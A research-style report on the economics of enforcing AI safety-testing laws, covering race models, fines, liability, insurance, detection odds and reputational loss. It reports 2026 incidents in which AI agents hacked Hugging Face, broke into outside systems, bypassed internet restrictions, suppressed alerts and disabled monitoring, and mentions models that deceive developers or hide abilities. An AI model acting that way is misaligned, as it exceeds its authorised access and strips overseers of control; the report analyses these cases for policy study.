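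These amounts are uncertain because Gan did not measure how much a lead is worth, but chose a value that made the companies in the model race at a speed he had assumed. A two-week lead is worth less if customers can easily switch to a better AI model a few months later. It could be worth much more if a company that is ahead can use its best model to build the next one faster.

Developers could also respond to safety rules by racing harder. In Gan's model, requiring every company to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, instead of 5%, leads companies to raise capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%, but it would have fallen further had they kept their old pace. Gan expects the same weakness in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety audits but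 sets no penalties or limit on speed.

### Taking away speed instead of money

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) examines sanctions that slow a company down. In its model, companies compete over many rounds for a large prize and gradually copy whichever strategy earns more. An unsafe company develops faster and avoids the cost of precautions, but it may lose everything in a disaster.

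If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development, the companies are better off as a group developing safely once the risk of disaster exceeds 33%. But without intervention, they settle on safe development only when the risk exceeds 78%. When the risk is between 33% and 78%, competition leads them to develop unsafely, and they all end up worse off.

Safe companies in the model can slow an unsafe rival, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it, but doing so slows them down too. Sanctions strong enough to stop the rival make safe development the more successful strategy when the risk is between 33% and 78%. When the risk is below 33%, strong sanctions that barely slow the safe companies do harm, because they suppress fast development that would have benefited the companies overall. Rewards for safe companies don't have this drawback in the model,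 but they usually reduce unsafe development less.

Han and colleagues also let the authorities catch unsafe companies and take everything they earned in that round, which is the closest their model comes to a fine. *To regulate or not* (2019), which introduced this kind of detection, calls it a simple form of regulation. This penalty made no difference to the results. But a company can earn at most 4 units in a round, and the prize is 10,000, so the fine is at most 0.04% of the prize, or $40 million if the prize were $100 billion. The result supports the critics of million-dollar caps, but it does not show that a multibillion-dollar fine would fail.

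*Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) describes a later version in which only companies that have made a voluntary safety commitment can be sanctioned. In that version, unsafe behaviour falls significantly without over-regulation. The state laws are partly similar because they penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, but they require the developer to have one.

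Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, added private regulators to their model, whom the government pays to inspect AI companies. They found that a detection rate of about 0.6 best aligned the companies' choices with society's interest. Too many companies were unsafe at lower rates, while at higher rates companies chose safety even where, in the model, taking risks would have been better for society.

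That figure depends on several assumptions:

- The regulator forces an unsafe company to develop at half the speed of a safe one. It doesn't fine the company.
- Companies know how good their regulator is before they decide whether to be safe.
- The prize, averaged over the rounds of the race, is 100 times the cost of precautions per round.
- Society's interest means the companies' combined payoffs, and a disaster hurts only the company that causes it.

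The last assumption leaves out the people an AI catastrophe would kill. When Bova and colleagues accounted for large harms to the public, over-regulation mattered less and higher detection rates were justified.

A state attorney general who caught 60% of breaches could not expect a $1 million penalty to deter them. In the two-company example, with a 60% chance of punishment, the fine would have to be about $22 billion. Suppose the regulator instead makes a company it catches go back and run the test, which cuts the company's chance of winning to 30%. If the rival runs the test, a 39% chance of being caught is then enough to deter the breach. Orders to delay or stop development can therefore deter a breach when a fine the company can afford would not, because they take away the lead that made the breach worthwhile.

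How the government pays private regulators matters too. Bova and colleagues first tried paying them only when they caught an unsafe company. Companies behaved well in front of a good regulator, so the regulator caught no one and lost money on its expensive tools. Regulators stopped investing, and the companies became unsafe again. Paying regulators unless they missed a breach worked much better, though the government then needed another way to discover missed breaches.

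An experiment with people also suggests that rivals can influence choices more than the threatened loss does. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants to race against each other. In each round, a player could advance one step safely or 1.5 steps unsafely. Unsafe moves raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or drawing.

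Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often people chose the unsafe move. They chose it more often after their opponent had done so, and generally more often when they were behind. The researchers found these patterns in exploratory analyses of 338 participants, after the data failed to support their preregistered hypotheses. A company's board and lawyers might take a 90% risk more seriously than someone playing a short game.

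### When the harm exceeds what the developer owns

Economists call a company judgment-proof if it can't pay for all the harm it may cause. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) summarises Steven Shavell's 1986 argument that such a company disregards any liability beyond its assets.

Suppose a developer owns $50 billion and a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage. A test that costs $200 million, mostly in delay, would lower the chance of the catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The test prevents $1 billion of expected harm, so it is well worth running. But the developer cannot pay more than $50 billion, so the test reduces its own expected loss by only $50 million, and it skips the test. Raising the damages to $2 trillion would not change its decision.

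A penalty for the skipped test avoids this problem because it applies before any catastrophe, as with the chemical tank described earlier. The developer saves a net $150 million by skipping the test. With p at 0.2, a penalty of $750 million would deter it, and a company with $50 billion could pay that.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants to use private lawsuits in a similar way. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes so large that nobody could compensate the victims. He proposes punitive damages in smaller cases, where a court can still remedy the harm but the developer's AI could have done far worse. He would also make developers strictly liable, so that victims would not have to prove negligence, as *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating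 AI Risk* explains.

Suppose, for example, that skipping a test creates a 1% chance of a near miss and a 0.01% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The catastrophe adds $100 million of expected harm that no court could make the developer pay for. If a court instead awards $10 billion in punitive damages after the near miss, which might have done only $5 million of damage, the developer expects to pay 1% of $10 billion, which is also $100 million.

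The proposal also includes compulsory insurance. Harvard College (2026), announcing a talk by Weil, describes a requirement that grows with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. Through its premiums, a developer would start paying immediately for some of the risk of harm beyond its assets. If it had to carry $100 billion of cover, and a test lowered the chance of a full claim by one in a thousand, running the test could reduce its premium by about $100 million. The insurer could offer that reduction only if it could tell whether the developer ran the test properly.

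Trout (2025) warns in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insured companies may take less care because someone else will pay, and that insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win customers or helped clients hide information. He recommends requiring insurance only for catastrophic risks, preferably through one specialised insurer that the developers own jointly. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurance company of its own. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the subject, but it didn't fund his paper.

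In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil conceded that punitive damages might lead developers to eliminate near misses, the small failures that result in lawsuits, without doing much about catastrophes. He would therefore award large punitive damages mainly for harms that developers can't prevent without also making a catastrophe less likely.

A court would find that hard to judge, and would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that didn't happen. In the example, if the chance were 0.1% instead of 0.01%, the punitive damages would rise from $10 billion to $100 billion, and the developer would be judgment-proof again unless its insurance covered the difference. The insurer could also run out of money. There may also be no near miss before the catastrophe.

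Other legal scholars, Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, see lawsuits mostly as a "gap-filler" until the government regulates AI properly, according to Weil (2024) in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. Weil disagrees, because liability puts the cost of the risk directly on the company creating it. The two approaches can work together, since regulators can fine a company for skipping a test even if no accident follows, and people who are harmed can sue even if lawmakers didn't think to require the right test.

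### Why developers paused in 2026

If competition were as strong as it is in the two-company example, developers would hardly ever stop voluntarily. Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 fits that prediction. The company dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

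A company that will pause only when it is well ahead is behaving much as *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) predicts. In the paper's model, two companies choose how fast to advance, and a disaster would end both companies' profits. When the risk is low, both race. When it is high, the leader pauses until safety research or its rival catches up, even if it cares only about profit, while the company behind keeps racing. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can last, so a modest penalty might help tip the companies towards restraint.

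Several developers did stop some of their work later in 2026, and no regulator had fined them for the incidents involved:

- **OpenAI, August.** After its agents hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It held back its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).
- **Anthropic, summer.** Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).
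- **OpenAI, September.** OpenAI paused training and other work in which its most capable models used tools. An agent had got around its internet restrictions, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).
- **OpenAI, October release.** OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

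These decisions show that competition did not prevent every expensive delay. If a full two-week delay costs a developer about $770 million in market position, as in the table above, even a partial pause could cost far more than a state penalty. But OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after restarting its largest run, so the August pause may have cost it little.

Fear of legal trouble is one possible explanation. A company whose software breaks into another company's systems can face lawsuits and investigations under laws older than SB 53. The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating AI developers when OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, according to Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026). SB 53's penalties can't have been the main reason, because the law did not cover the hack.

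Security is a simpler explanation for the September pause. OpenAI had agents it could not reliably contain, and it stopped the work in which they used tools. Ordinary commercial interest could explain the shelved release, because businesses have good reason not to buy a model that goes beyond its instructions. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models this kind of incentive, in which customers bear some of the costs of unsafe models, so a provider can charge more for a safer one.

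The explanations predict different behaviour. If legal exposure matters most, developers should pause mainly after incidents with outside victims or after investigators contact them. If security matters most, they should stop only the systems they can't contain and restart them once they have fixed the controls. A developer worried about a shared catastrophe should slow down even when its controls are working and no one has been hurt, and should do so more readily when its rivals slow down too. Internal records showing who asked for each pause, and when, would help to distinguish these motives.

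Rivals also need to see each other slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide their newest capabilities for a while, because a company can build a lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues find the opposite. With two teams and the values used earlier, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the teams know each other's capabilities. Their teams choose a safety level only once, so a team that knows its rival is close behind cuts precautions and cannot later agree on a slower pace. Frontier developers release models repeatedly and can react to each other, which is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model.

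Most of the 2026 pauses followed failures that the developers had noticed, and some of those failures had harmed other organisations. Skipping a test may cause no visible failure for months, or ever. A developer that stops work after its agents attack another company could still skip a slow test when a rival is about to release a model.

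## How likely a breach is to be found and punished

All four views depend on p, the chance that the authorities find a breach and punish it. The examples so far mostly assumed that p was 20%. Nobody has measured the real figure for AI testing laws, which are too new, but it is easier to estimate in parts. A developer pays a penalty only if five things happen:

1. Someone notices the breach.
2. The enforcer learns of it.
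3. The enforcer has the staff and the will to act.
4. The enforcer can prove the breach.
5. The law survives any challenge until the case is over.

Suppose each of these has a 70% chance once the ones before it have happened. Then

p = 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17.

The developer has only about a 17% chance of paying, even though each of the five steps is more likely than not to succeed. A $1 million penalty would therefore cost it about $168,000 on average, and a penalty would have to reach about $119 million to offset a $20 million gain. Making one of the steps certain would raise the chance of paying only to 24%.

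Some breaches are also much more likely to be found than others. Anyone can see that a transparency report is missing from a website, but outsiders can't see that a developer skipped a test.

### Who notices

In July 2026, Hugging Face noticed an attack by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

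Other incidents took months to emerge. Anthropic revealed at the end of July that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic found them only when it reviewed about 141,000 test runs in July. California alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The public did not learn of the alleged access until September.

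Close monitoring can catch problems much faster. In late July, during cyber evaluations run by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Wright (2026) reports in *AI Round-Up* that the institute's security team spotted the traffic leaving its network and contained the incident within about an hour.

None of these methods would catch a skipped test. Hugging Face could see an intruder in its own systems, but a skipped test doesn't disturb anybody's systems. Anthropic could find old incidents because it had records of the runs, but a skipped test leaves no run to review. To find one, a reviewer has to check each of the developer's promises against the records. Employees who expected the test might notice, but they may not know that the developer promised it in its framework, and the manager who cancelled it has a reason to keep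 quiet.

The 2026 cases probably make detection look more likely than it is, because they include only incidents that eventually came to light. Records may also be incomplete. In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

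SB 53 gives developers little reason to look harder for incidents. The deadline for reporting an incident runs from the day the developer discovers it, but the law doesn't define "discover", as Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* points out. A developer that reviews its records every week could face a deadline months before one that rarely reviews them.

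In August, late in the legislative session, OpenAI asked California to make developers monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. One expert told Fortune (2026) that the change might also help OpenAI by hindering its competitors. Such monitoring would expose more break-ins, but again would not reveal a missing test.

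### How the enforcer learns of it

The people who notice a breach often have no duty to tell the enforcer. State officials said, for example, that the Hugging Face hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho. Developers report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, not to the Attorney General, who brings the cases. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that SB 53 gives private parties no right to sue over its main duties. A competitor that knew about a skipped test could therefore only pass on what it knew.

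The Attorney General can learn much more by asking. Rob Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October. According to the complaint he filed in November, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI reported these incidents itself, and they have not been confirmed as attacks. Bonta says the full extent of the company's violations is still unknown. A highly publicised hack also prompted his questions, and a skipped test wouldn't give him a similar reason to ask.

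Accounts differ on how the European Union learned of the same hack. The Chinese news article *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to an earlier Euractiv report that OpenAI had notified the EU under the Act. Both could be true if the notification came after the post.

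The AI Office has since opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build products on someone else's model. Those companies can tell when a provider has withheld technical documents, but they usually can't see whether it ran its safety tests. The whistleblower tool is the most likely of the three to reveal a skipped test.

### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office can also demand information without waiting for a complaint. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. Mätzler's firm represents providers of general-purpose AI models, so he has an interest in the subject but also direct knowledge of the requests. Wright gives the same date.

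An article on the legal site Mondaq gives 29 August instead. That can't be the date of the first requests, because Euractiv reported on 26 August, citing the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, that they had gone out that week. She posted about them on LinkedIn the following weekend, which may explain the later date. The Commission confirmed the requests to the press on 1 September, which probably explains why Mills placed them in September.

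Virkkunen said the Commission had asked some developers of the most advanced models, whom she did not name, how they protected their models from theft by people or by AI. It also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitored a model after release. Euractiv and Mondaq both report that separate questions about copyright went to more than 30 companies, so the Commission probably questioned far fewer about safety.

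In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information, according to a report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

A provider asked directly about a particular test it had skipped would have to admit this, refuse to answer, or lie and risk a further fine. It could more easily answer general questions about its safety practices without mentioning the skipped test. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk also describes, argued that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations and that the EU needs the capacity to check them. The Commission can evaluate a model's current abilities itself, but this doesn't show whether the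 provider tested the model before release.

### Staff and willingness to act

No penalty under SB 53 or fine under Article 101 appears to have been announced by early December 2026. The open letter still urged the Commission to go beyond information requests and use evaluations, market removal and fines. California sued OpenAI on 16 November under the Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) and IBTimes UK.

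The lack of penalties so far is little evidence of how likely a breach is to be found and punished. SB 53 has applied for less than a year and the European Commission has had the power to fine for only four months, while a serious investigation can take years. The Commission's quick start suggests it is willing to act.

In 2025 California Attorney General Bonta announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). Such a team could probably examine one developer's testing in detail, but it would struggle to check every release by five or six developers.

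Governments also compete with the developers for the same people. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, one of its contributors has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. The report concludes that California needs to strengthen its arrangements for evaluating models and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

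After the Hugging Face hack, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other attorneys general, from states including Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania, demanded that OpenAI stop the tests that had led to it. None of those states has a testing law like California's. These officials were willing to act after a hack that made headlines around the world, but an attorney general with many other cases may be much less eager to pursue a cancelled test that drew no publicity.

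### Proving it: the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and wrote in the model's system card, a published safety report, that this was the first launch it was treating as "High" in cybersecurity. The company had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level and chose the label as a precaution.

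The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, argued that the label made a commitment in OpenAI's framework apply. The framework calls for special safeguards against a model that deceives its developer, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities, and the group said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that its tests had not shown that ability.

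OpenAI called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the system card. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher gives the Midas Project's side and points out that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model's release.

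The Midas Project made its accusation publicly and does not appear to have filed a formal complaint. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Nolan reported no outcome when she returned to the dispute in July in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026), and none seems to have become public since. By then the Midas Project was arguing that the models behind the Hugging Face hack, which reportedly operated alone for days, clearly had long-range autonomy. Those were different models, so the hack doesn't settle what GPT-5.3-Codex could do.

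California could win in court by persuading a judge either that the framework required the safeguards however autonomous the model was, or that the model was autonomous enough to need them. If the first argument had a 50% chance of succeeding, and the second had a 30% chance when the first failed, the state would win 65% of the time. This case is favourable to the state because OpenAI's own published documents contain much of the evidence.

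Other promises would be harder to enforce. OpenAI says in its framework that it will halt further development of a model that reaches "Critical" in cybersecurity until it has specified suitable safeguards. One way for a model to reach that level is to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. The head of the Midas Project thought the July hack met the standard on a plain reading, but he conceded the wording was open to dispute because the models might not have exploited the most severe kind of flaw.

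Outsiders can also have trouble finding out which model a company tested. On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version of its Deep Think system, which scored far higher on a reasoning benchmark than Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher reports that Google first told the Midas Project that the evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, then added that it had run further safety evaluations. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety report, and Gallagher suspects that the new Deep Think was already running on that model. Only someone with the power to demand Google's records could prove which account is right.

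### Federal efforts to override state laws

A state could prove a breach and still lose its case because the federal government had overridden the law. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that aims at a uniform national AI policy and discourages state regulation. The order can't repeal a state statute, but it directs the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Scott Wiener, an author of California AI legislation, called the order "outrageous", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

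Congress could override the state laws. The White House recommended this in March 2026 and, according to Gallagher, proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks to replace them. Under that plan, the chance of being found and punished would fall to zero for most of the breaches that the state laws now penalise. The FRONTIER Act would also override the state laws, but it would replace them with federal duties and daily penalties, so the chance of punishment would depend on federal inspectors and lawyers.

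The midterm elections in November made the White House's version less likely. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report. Democrats are unlikely to remove state rules without replacing them, though a compromise could include some kind of override.

The longer a case takes, the more likely it is that Congress or a court will disable the state law before the case ends. If the chance of that is 8% each year, the law has an 85% chance of lasting through a two-year case and a 66% chance of lasting through a five-year one. A developer that expects to be able to delay a case might therefore give the penalty less weight. The EU's fines don't face this risk, since Congress can't override European law, although the Commission could still come under political pressure to be lenient with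 American companies.

### A benchmark from corporate fraud

Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales estimated in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023) that only about a third of fraud at large listed American companies comes to light in normal times. Because nobody can count frauds that stay hidden, they studied the 2002 collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that had audited Enron. Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to distrust the old accounts, and investors and regulators looked harder at these companies.

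The researchers compared the former Andersen clients with other companies. Suppose, as a simplified example, that fraud came to light at 3% of the former clients and 1% of the others. If both groups were equally dishonest and the extra scrutiny from new auditors exposed every fraud, then 3% of the companies in each group had committed fraud, and ordinary scrutiny had caught one fraud in three. The real detection rate would be lower if the new auditors missed some frauds, and higher if Andersen's clients had been more dishonest than other companies.

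The one-third detection rate for fraud at listed companies is probably too high for skipped AI tests, because those companies have yearly audits by outside accountants and investors can make money by exposing false accounts. The estimate also covers only whether a fraud comes to light. If one skipped test in three came to the enforcer's attention, and the remaining steps had chances of 60%, 70% and 85%, the chance that a breach is found and punished (p) would be about 12%.

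### What Illinois' audits could change

From 2028, independent audits in Illinois should help uncover breaches of safety frameworks, as new auditors helped uncover fraud at Andersen's former clients. An auditor with unredacted documents can compare a developer's promises with its test records and find tests it skipped. Part of the audit report becomes public, so officials in all three states could learn of a breach from it.

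The table compares a missing report with a skipped test, with and without an audit. All the chances in it are assumptions. Those for a skipped test without an audit reflect how little an outsider can see.

| Step | Missing report | Skipped test, no audit | Skipped test, with audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone notices | 100% | 50% | 90% |
| The enforcer learns of it | 95% | 30% | 80% |
| The enforcer acts | 60% | 60% | 60% |
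| The enforcer proves it | 95% | 70% | 90% |
| The law survives | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| **p** | **46%** | **5%** | **33%** |
| Average cost of a $1 million penalty | $460,000 | $54,000 | $330,000 |

On these figures, an audit makes punishment for a skipped test about six times as likely and cuts the penalty needed to offset a $20 million gain from about $370 million to about $61 million. That is still far above the state caps unless a court counts many violations. Without an audit, guaranteeing that the law survives would raise the chance of punishment only from 5% to 6%.

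The audits could also miss breaches or report them too late. An auditor might decide that a developer that skipped one test out of forty has still substantially complied. The developer could redact the details that would let an official identify the breach. An annual audit may come many months after a release, when the developer has already made its sales. The auditor's fee can't depend on what it finds, so the auditor earns nothing extra by looking harder, although it may lose officials' trust if it misses an obvious breach.

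## What a developer loses in reputation

Some defenders of low caps think the $1 million penalty matters less than the announcement that comes with it. If California's Attorney General proved that a developer had skipped a safety test, customers might leave, lenders might charge more and staff might resign, which together could cost the developer far more than the penalty. Economists who measured such losses in other industries found large losses when a company had wronged its own customers or investors, but no detectable losses when it had wronged outsiders.

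### Measuring the loss

Researchers usually run an event study, which compares a company's share price after bad news with the price it would probably have had without the news. Suppose the shares of a company worth $100 billion usually move 1.2% for every 1% move in the market. If the market rises 1% on the day of the news and the shares fall 1.8%, the abnormal fall is 3%, or $3 billion.

Part of that $3 billion is money that investors expect the company to pay out. If the company owes $200 million in fines, $300 million in damages and $500 million in repairs, the other $2 billion is its reputational loss:

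reputational loss = abnormal fall in value − fines − damages − repair costs.

The estimate of reputational loss includes any other loss the researchers failed to subtract from the fall in share price. If a regulator also stops a profitable practice, for example, the lost profit counts as reputational loss even if nobody trusts the company less. Rumours make the estimate too low, because part of the fall then happens before the day the researchers study.

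### Wronging customers and investors

In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), Karpoff, Lee and Martin studied all 585 cases that US federal authorities brought against companies for misreporting their finances between 1978 and 2002. They added up the abnormal returns on each day when news of a case came out, from the first suspicions to the final settlement. The 384 companies with enough data lost 38% of their market value on average, and $152.5 billion in total.

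False accounts inflate a company's share price, so part of the fall when they are exposed only removes that inflation. Karpoff and colleagues attributed 24.5% of the total loss to this correction, 3.3% to fines and 5.5% to investors' lawsuits. The remaining two-thirds, about $101.5 billion, was reputational loss, roughly 7.5 times the fines and lawsuits combined. Even when they raised their estimate of the correction by half, the reputational loss was more than five times these penalties. The average company lost $397 million and the median company $21.5 million, because a few very large cases account for much of the total.

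American enforcement cases can produce announcements for years, which makes the losses hard to add up. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, instead used British cases from 2001 to 2011. The Financial Services Authority and the London Stock Exchange then normally announced a case only after finishing their investigation, and published the penalty the same day. Investors rarely sued afterwards. From 341 announcements, the researchers kept 40 that involved listed companies, had not leaked and gave the exact payments.

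Over the three days around the announcement, these companies lost an average of 1.68% of their value. Fines accounted for 0.15% of their value and compensation for 0.12%, so the remaining 1.41% was reputational loss. That is about nine times the fines, or about five times the fines and compensation together.

In 26 of the 40 cases, the company had wronged customers or investors, for instance by selling them unsuitable products or publishing misleading advertisements. The reputational loss in these cases averaged 2.31% of the company's value. This loss was about the same whether or not the misconduct had clearly been profitable, so lost profits from the banned practices don't seem to explain it.

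### Wronging outsiders

In the other 14 British cases, the victims had no dealings with the company, and its shares didn't fall measurably. Armour and colleagues had expected this. Customers who learn that a company cheated other customers have reason to demand better terms or leave, but they have less reason to do so if it harmed strangers. Investors may even have been relieved that the regulator had found nothing worse. With only 14 cases, however, the estimate is imprecise, and the true loss could still be 1% of a company's value.

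Pollution cases give a similar result from a larger sample. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies lost value when they broke environmental laws, but that the losses were similar in size to the legal penalties. The study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, with known penalties for 148 of them, according to a summary of the same title by the asset manager Mirova. First reports of an allegation cut share prices by 1.69% on average. When cases that first became public at settlement were excluded, about a fifth of the loss was left to attribute to reputation, and that amount could not be distinguished from zero. Share prices also fell further in cases that ended in larger fines or damages, as they would if investors were mainly estimating those costs.

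Mirova points out that the data end before social media and mandatory sustainability reports, which may have made investors care more about pollution. But *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) confirmed the original result and found no significant average reputational loss in more recent cases either.

If customers and investors don't punish harm to outsiders, the law has to. A VoxEU column on the British study concluded that regulators should impose much larger penalties for wronging third parties than for wronging customers. Wehrly's *CEJS Fellowship Summary* explains that the legal and reputational penalties together should match the harm to society, so the legal penalty should be larger when the reputational one is smaller.

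### Who is worse off when a developer skips a test

The catastrophes that the state laws describe would mostly hurt people who had never dealt with the developer. Testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen protects the public, but a company that uses the model to write advertisements gets the same service whether or not the developer ran the test. The closest parallel in the British study is a bank's checks against money laundering, which are meant to stop its clients from harming other people. Armour and colleagues classed failures in these checks as wrongs to third parties.

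Some breaches would worry customers more. A business that lets AI agents read its files or run its software has a direct interest in tests for loss of control, because it could be the first victim if the agents ignore their limits. A developer that lied about a safety test could also lose customers, even if the test protected only outsiders, because customers would have reason to doubt its other claims about security and privacy. The table applies this reasoning to four breaches.

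| Breach | Who is worse off | Likely reputational loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the state a risk summary late | State officials, who lack the information | Very small |
| Skips a promised pathogen test and admits it | The public | Small |
| Skips a test of whether agents stay within their permissions | Outsiders, and businesses whose systems the agents can reach | Larger |
| Claims to have run a test that it skipped | Customers and investors who relied on the claim | Larger |

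Reputation could correct a weakness in the state penalties if customers punish lies more than omissions. In the earlier example, with a 20% chance of punishment, admitting a skipped test cost a developer $1 million and lying about it cost $400,000 on average. If exposure of the lie also cost the developer $3 million in lost business, lying would cost as much as admitting, and any larger loss would make admitting cheaper. This assumes that customers forgive a developer that admits skipping the test. If they don't, exposure of the lie would have to cost another $5 million for each $1 million of business lost through the admission.

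### How large the loss would have to be

Write D for the reputational loss, and suppose for simplicity that customers learn of a breach only when the authorities punish it. The earlier condition for compliance, that the expected sanction, pF, at least equals the gain, b, becomes

p × (F + D) ≥ b.

The table uses three gains from earlier sections: the $20 million example, the $72 million from two weeks of sales, and the $770 million that a two-week lead might be worth in a race for a $100 billion market. The penalty is $1 million, and the developer's value is set at $500 billion for illustration.

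| Gain from the breach | Reputational loss needed if p is 20% | As a share of the developer's value | Reputational loss needed if p is 5% | As a share of the developer's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $99 million | 0.02% | $399 million | 0.08% |
| $72 million | $359 million | 0.07% | $1.4 billion | 0.29% |
| $770 million | $3.8 billion | 0.77% | $15.4 billion | 3.1% |

A loss of 2.31%, the British average for wronging customers or investors, would cost this developer about $11.6 billion. That would deter every breach in the table except the largest at the lower chance of punishment. If the developer lost nothing, as the British and environmental studies suggest for harm to outsiders, the $1 million penalty would deter none of them. The low cap may therefore be enough to deter a false safety claim, which wrongs customers or investors, but far too low to deter skipping a pathogen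 test, which puts outsiders at risk.

A defender of low caps can't just multiply the penalty by nine, because nine times $1 million is only $9 million, too little to deter any breach in the table. Armour and colleagues found that the reputational loss was unrelated to the size of the payment, so a small fine could accompany a large loss, and a larger fine would not necessarily increase that loss.

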